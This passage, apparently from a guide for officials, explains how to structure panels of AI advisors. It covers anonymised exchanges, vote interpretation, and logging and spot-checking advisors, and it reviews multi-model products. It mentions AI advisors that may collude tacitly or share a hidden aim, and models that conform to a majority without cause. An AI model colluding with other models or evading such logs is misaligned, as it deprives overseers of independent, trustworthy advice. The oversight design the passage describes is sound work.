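**Panels should vary in their base models and evidence, not only in their personas.** In Lorenz and Fritz's panels, one round of feedback removed most of the disagreement between personas. Using different base models helps more, but leading models still make many of the same mistakes. *One Axis No Brake* reports that, on multiple-choice questions, adding agents, using more varied models or including a stronger member did not fix the problems caused by exchange between models. Giving the models more information before they revised their answers did help.

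Variety may also protect an advisor who is right but outnumbered. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate they had read. In panels without variety, judges in a right minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority did. In diverse panels, the reverse was true.

All these findings come from AI models, and there is less support for giving advisors different evidence than for using different base models. Each advisor can get the whole safety report and a different extra source, though someone has to spend time preparing those sources. If one model is much more accurate than the others, the official should rely on it instead of letting weaker models outvote it.

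**Panels should be small.** The ten judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli's nine were equivalent to about two, and their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain. Compared with having one AI advisor, people in Tsuchiya and Baba's study saw some gain from having three but no reliable gain from having five.

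Three advisors are therefore a sensible default, though the official may leave out an unusual model that would have caught a problem. A fourth or fifth advisor is worth adding if past reports with known outcomes show that it makes different mistakes from the others, or if a formula combines the answers so that nobody has to read them all.

### During an exchange

**Models should receive each other's reasons and sources without names or vote counts.** Models follow a displayed majority even when it carries no information. When Shu showed models random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of the changes they then made were towards the majority. Names matter too. In tests by Choi and colleagues, removing the labels for "own" and "peer" answers made one model much less likely to defer.

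The benefit is probably modest. On the 280 pieces of code that Shu could compare across all conditions, the models were unanimous 84% of the time after a second look alone, about 90% after seeing real verdicts without reasons, and 94% after a full exchange. Reasons often reveal the verdict, and a program that removes verdicts may also remove something useful. The evidence comes from AI models, and it supports hiding names more strongly than hiding counts.

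A reliable record of each advisor's past accuracy could be worth adding back. So could each advisor's confidence, if it is well calibrated, meaning that advisors who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debate beat a majority vote on six sets of reasoning questions when the first answers were diverse and the models took account of each other's calibrated confidence.

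**Oversight systems should log all contact between advisors**, including messages, shared files, shared memory and web access. The case for this is mostly theoretical, apart from METR's finding about supposedly isolated agents. A log also cannot reveal tacit collusion.

Logs are also useful with honest advisors. Lorenz and Fritz used their panellists' written reasons to find a misread question. They also removed parts of the briefing to see what the estimates depended on. On one benchmark, hiding the names of the AI agents and the benchmark reduced the correlation between estimates and true success rates from 0.97 to −0.22. An official could likewise remove one certificate and ask again in a fresh session. Logs are easy to store but take time to read, so a program should flag unexpected contact. If the advisors have no tools, memory or shared files, the ordinary transcript is a complete log.

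### Reading the result

**The official should see the first answers and every later change.** People in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment hardly double-counted when they saw the separate estimates. The original reasons should also stay visible, because facts can get lost in discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe both this loss and a narrowing of viewpoints when AI models deliberate.

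This rule rests on experiments with people, but none tested a screen that shows how an AI panel's answers changed. The main drawback is that it takes up the official's attention. To limit this, Tsuchiya and Baba suggest highlighting the minority view and arranging the advisors' reasons so that they are easy to compare. If the full history is too much to read, the official should see at least the first vote and the dissenting reason.

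**Unanimity after advisors confer should count as little more than one opinion.** In Batra and colleagues' long test, three debating copies of a model were worth at most 1.07 independent voters on questions that had first divided them. The evidence from AI models is good, though most of it concerns small models or copies of one model. Under this rule, the official will sometimes pay for an unnecessary inspection when the consensus was well founded. The rule no longer applies once the official has checked the document that changed the advisors' minds, because the verdict then rests on the document.

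Unanimous first answers deserve more trust, but how much more depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from four families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions, although two of those six turned out to be marking errors. They were unanimous and wrong on none of the 530 mathematics problems. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous first-round answers to medical questions were wrong.

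**Disagreement should go to a further check.** In Shu's full set of 600 pieces of code, the majority was right 65% of the time when the first vote was four to three and 86% when the margin was wider, so a check is more useful on close votes. It should come before the exchange, or at least depend on the first vote. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running the code on some test cases. This corrected a few majority verdicts before the exchange but changed none afterwards, because hardly any close votes were left.

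Studies of AI models and of people, including the mammogram studies, support this rule. The amount of extra review it requires depends on how often the advisors disagree. A poor reviewer can make results worse. In *Beyond AI advice*, results were 1 to 3 points worse than with ordinary AI advice when the person breaking the tie came from the least accurate third, and 6 to 17 points better when that person came from the most accurate third. If no competent reviewer or inspector is available, the official should postpone the decision or choose the safer option.

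Some unanimous verdicts need a check too, and telling the advisors to disagree is not enough. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving the models documents with contrary evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. If 15% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and contrary evidence overturns 20% of those and 4% of the right ones, it will overturn 30 wrong verdicts and 34 right ones in every thousand. Since more than half of the overturned verdicts in this example were right, an overturned verdict is a good reason to send an inspector but not to adopt the opposite verdict.

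### Matching the arrangement to the question

| Type of question | Example | Arrangement | How to use the answers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimate | Hours of repair work | Keep advisors apart, with an exchange only if their estimates are far apart | Take the median and keep the first spread as a warning | People and AI models |
| Facts spread over advisors | Each advisor searched a different archive | Each lists its facts and sources, then all read the combined list and answer again | Check that the final reasons cover every listed fact | People, with weak results for AI models |
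| Checkable reasoning | Do the inspection dates fit the delivery records? | Private answers first, then an exchange of reasons | Check the disputed step against the records | Theory and AI models |
| Judgement that nobody can check | Does the contractor seem honest? | Keep advisors apart | Keep the dissent visible and ask an experienced colleague | People |
| Advisors who may share an aim | All three may favour approval | Keep advisors apart in fresh sessions | Demand original documents and inspect some unanimous cases at random | Mostly theory |

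Pooling facts is unnecessary if every advisor can read all the archives, and advisors with opposed aims should be allowed to rebut each other.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways for debating models to settle on an answer. Requiring consensus worked better than voting on knowledge questions but worse on reasoning questions. An official who lets advisors discuss dates and records should therefore not make them agree at the end.

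### One safety report under three arrangements

Suppose advisor B notices the forged inspection date on page 14, but advisors A and C miss it. The table shows one possible outcome for each arrangement.

| Step | Advisors kept apart | Open exchange | Private answers, then exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The advisors read the report | Screen: "Three advisors working separately" | Screen: "Advisors conferring" | Screen: "Three first answers saved" |
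| 2. The advisors exchange views, if allowed | No exchange. Screen: "Three answers ready" | A writes that the paperwork is complete, and B and C read this before they answer. Screen: "Advisors conferring" | Each rereads the report with the others' reasons and sources, but without names or vote counts. Screen: "Exchange under way" |
| 3. The official reads the answers | A: sound. B: unsound, because of the date on page 14. C: sound | "All three advisors: sound", with one joint explanation | First answers: sound, unsound, sound. Final answers: all unsound. A and C changed because of page 14 and the delivery record |
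| 4. The official acts | Compares page 14 with the delivery record | Has no particular entry to check | Compares page 14 with the delivery record |

B might have persuaded the others in the open exchange, and the screen would then show three verdicts of "unsound" and the reason. Even if B had given way to A and C in the other exchange, the screen would still show B's first answer and the note about page 14, so the official could find the forged date.

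To interpret the votes, suppose each advisor is right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier simple model. Suppose also that after an exchange between the advisors, almost every split vote becomes unanimous for the original majority.

| What the official sees | What the official may infer |
|---|---|
| 3–0, advisors kept apart | The verdict is right about 74% of the time (93% if the advisors were independent) |
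| 2–1, advisors kept apart | The majority is right about 70% of the time, no better than one advisor, so an inspector should decide |
| 3–0 after an open exchange | The verdict is right about 73% of the time, and the official cannot tell whether the advisors disagreed at first |
| 2–1 after an open exchange | One advisor held out after reading the others, so its reason deserves a check |
| 3–0 in private, still 3–0 after the exchange | About 74%, because the exchange has added little |
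| 2–1 in private, then 3–0 | Still about 70%, unless the advisor that changed cites a record the official can check |
| 2–1 in private, still 2–1 | About 70%, and the exchange should have made clear what the advisors disagree about |
| 3–0 in private, then 2–1 | One advisor has found a problem during the exchange, so an inspector should look at it |

Out of a hundred reports, advisors working separately disagree on about 25, which the official sends to an inspector. They agree on a wrong verdict in about 19 others, which go uninspected. When the advisors discuss the reports openly first, the official orders almost no inspections and misses about 27 wrong verdicts. If the advisors instead answer privately before exchanging reasons, and the official orders an inspection whenever those private answers differ, there are again about 25 inspections and 19 missed errors. The exchange can then help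 the inspector decide where to look, and it may uncover some of the 19.

Most of those 19 come from mistakes the advisors share, and none of the three arrangements does much to catch these. Inspecting one in five unanimous reports at random adds 15 inspections and catches about four more wrong verdicts. These inspections also give the office a record of how often unanimous advisors are wrong on its own reports, which the official can use in place of the assumed 70% and 0.6.

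### Judging before or after the advice

It is still unclear whether the official should reach a verdict before seeing the advisors' answers. *Beyond AI advice* supports judging separately, with a second person settling disagreements. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, this approach was more accurate than ordinary AI advice, by 8 points when the first person came from the least accurate third and by 1.9 points when they came from the most accurate third. The paper also raises the concern that people who always start from AI advice may lose the skill to judge for themselves. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, however, found that people used others' opinions better when they had not formed their own.

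Neither result establishes whether officials should judge a case before reading the models' advice. The procedure in *Beyond AI advice* also changes who makes the final decision, and Tsuchiya and Baba had no group that read the advice before judging. A direct test would randomly assign officials to judge before or after reading the same panel's answers and let all of them make the final decision.

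Until someone runs that test, writing down a verdict before consulting the advisors seems a reasonable default for an official who knows the site, and it takes only a few minutes. An official who doesn't know the site may do better to start with the advisors' reasons.

### Products that consult several models

Several products already follow some of these rules. They differ mainly in which model reads the others' answers and what reaches the user.

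| Product | What the advisors see of each other | What another model does | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Council (Andrej Karpathy) | Nothing at first, then the others' anonymous answers, which they rank | A "chairman" reads the question, answers and rankings | The chairman's final response |
| Model Council (Perplexity) | Nothing | A "synthesizer" compares the answers | A combined answer that shows agreement and conflict |
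| Council (Microsoft) | Nothing | Another model summarises the reports | Both full reports and the summary |
| Critique (Microsoft) | Claude reads and improves GPT's draft | No separate model | One report |

**LLM Council** follows the rules on private first answers and on hiding names. But the chairman sees the models' rankings, which can influence it much as a vote count would. In the default set-up that VentureBeat describes, the chairman is Gemini 3, and a Gemini 3 model is also one of the four advisors. Models tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them, so a chairman from outside the panel would be safer. Language Log quotes Karpathy describing the program as a simple local web app, and he has posted it on GitHub, so an office could adapt it to store every first answer and send disagreements to a person.

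Model Council is closer to keeping the advisors apart. *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* reports that it sends a question to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and that a synthesizer then analyses the discrepancies between their answers. The blogger lucijatomsic, in *Perplexity Just Automated Model Testing*, adds that the service costs $200 a month and shows users all three answers. If it does show them, users can check the synthesizer's summary against the originals.

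According to the same blogger, Model Council treats agreement as a sign of high confidence and disagreement as a reason to verify. Verifying disagreements is sound advice, although the user still has to do it. Treating agreement as a sign of high confidence is riskier. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* also advertises a "higher-confidence answer", but under the worked example's assumptions, agreement between three leading models raises the chance of a right verdict only from 70% to about 74%.

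Microsoft's Council already follows the rule about showing first answers. With only two models, no majority can make a disagreement look settled when it isn't. Critique may suit someone who needs a well-checked draft, but an official deciding whether to approve a building site also needs to know whether the models disagreed.

A chairman or synthesizer is another model that can make mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85% to 79%, a fall that could be due to chance. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal (2025) also questions whether more complex multi-model systems give better answers. Before paying for the extra stages, an office could run a product on old safety reports with known outcomes and compare its final answers with a simple vote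 over the models' first answers.
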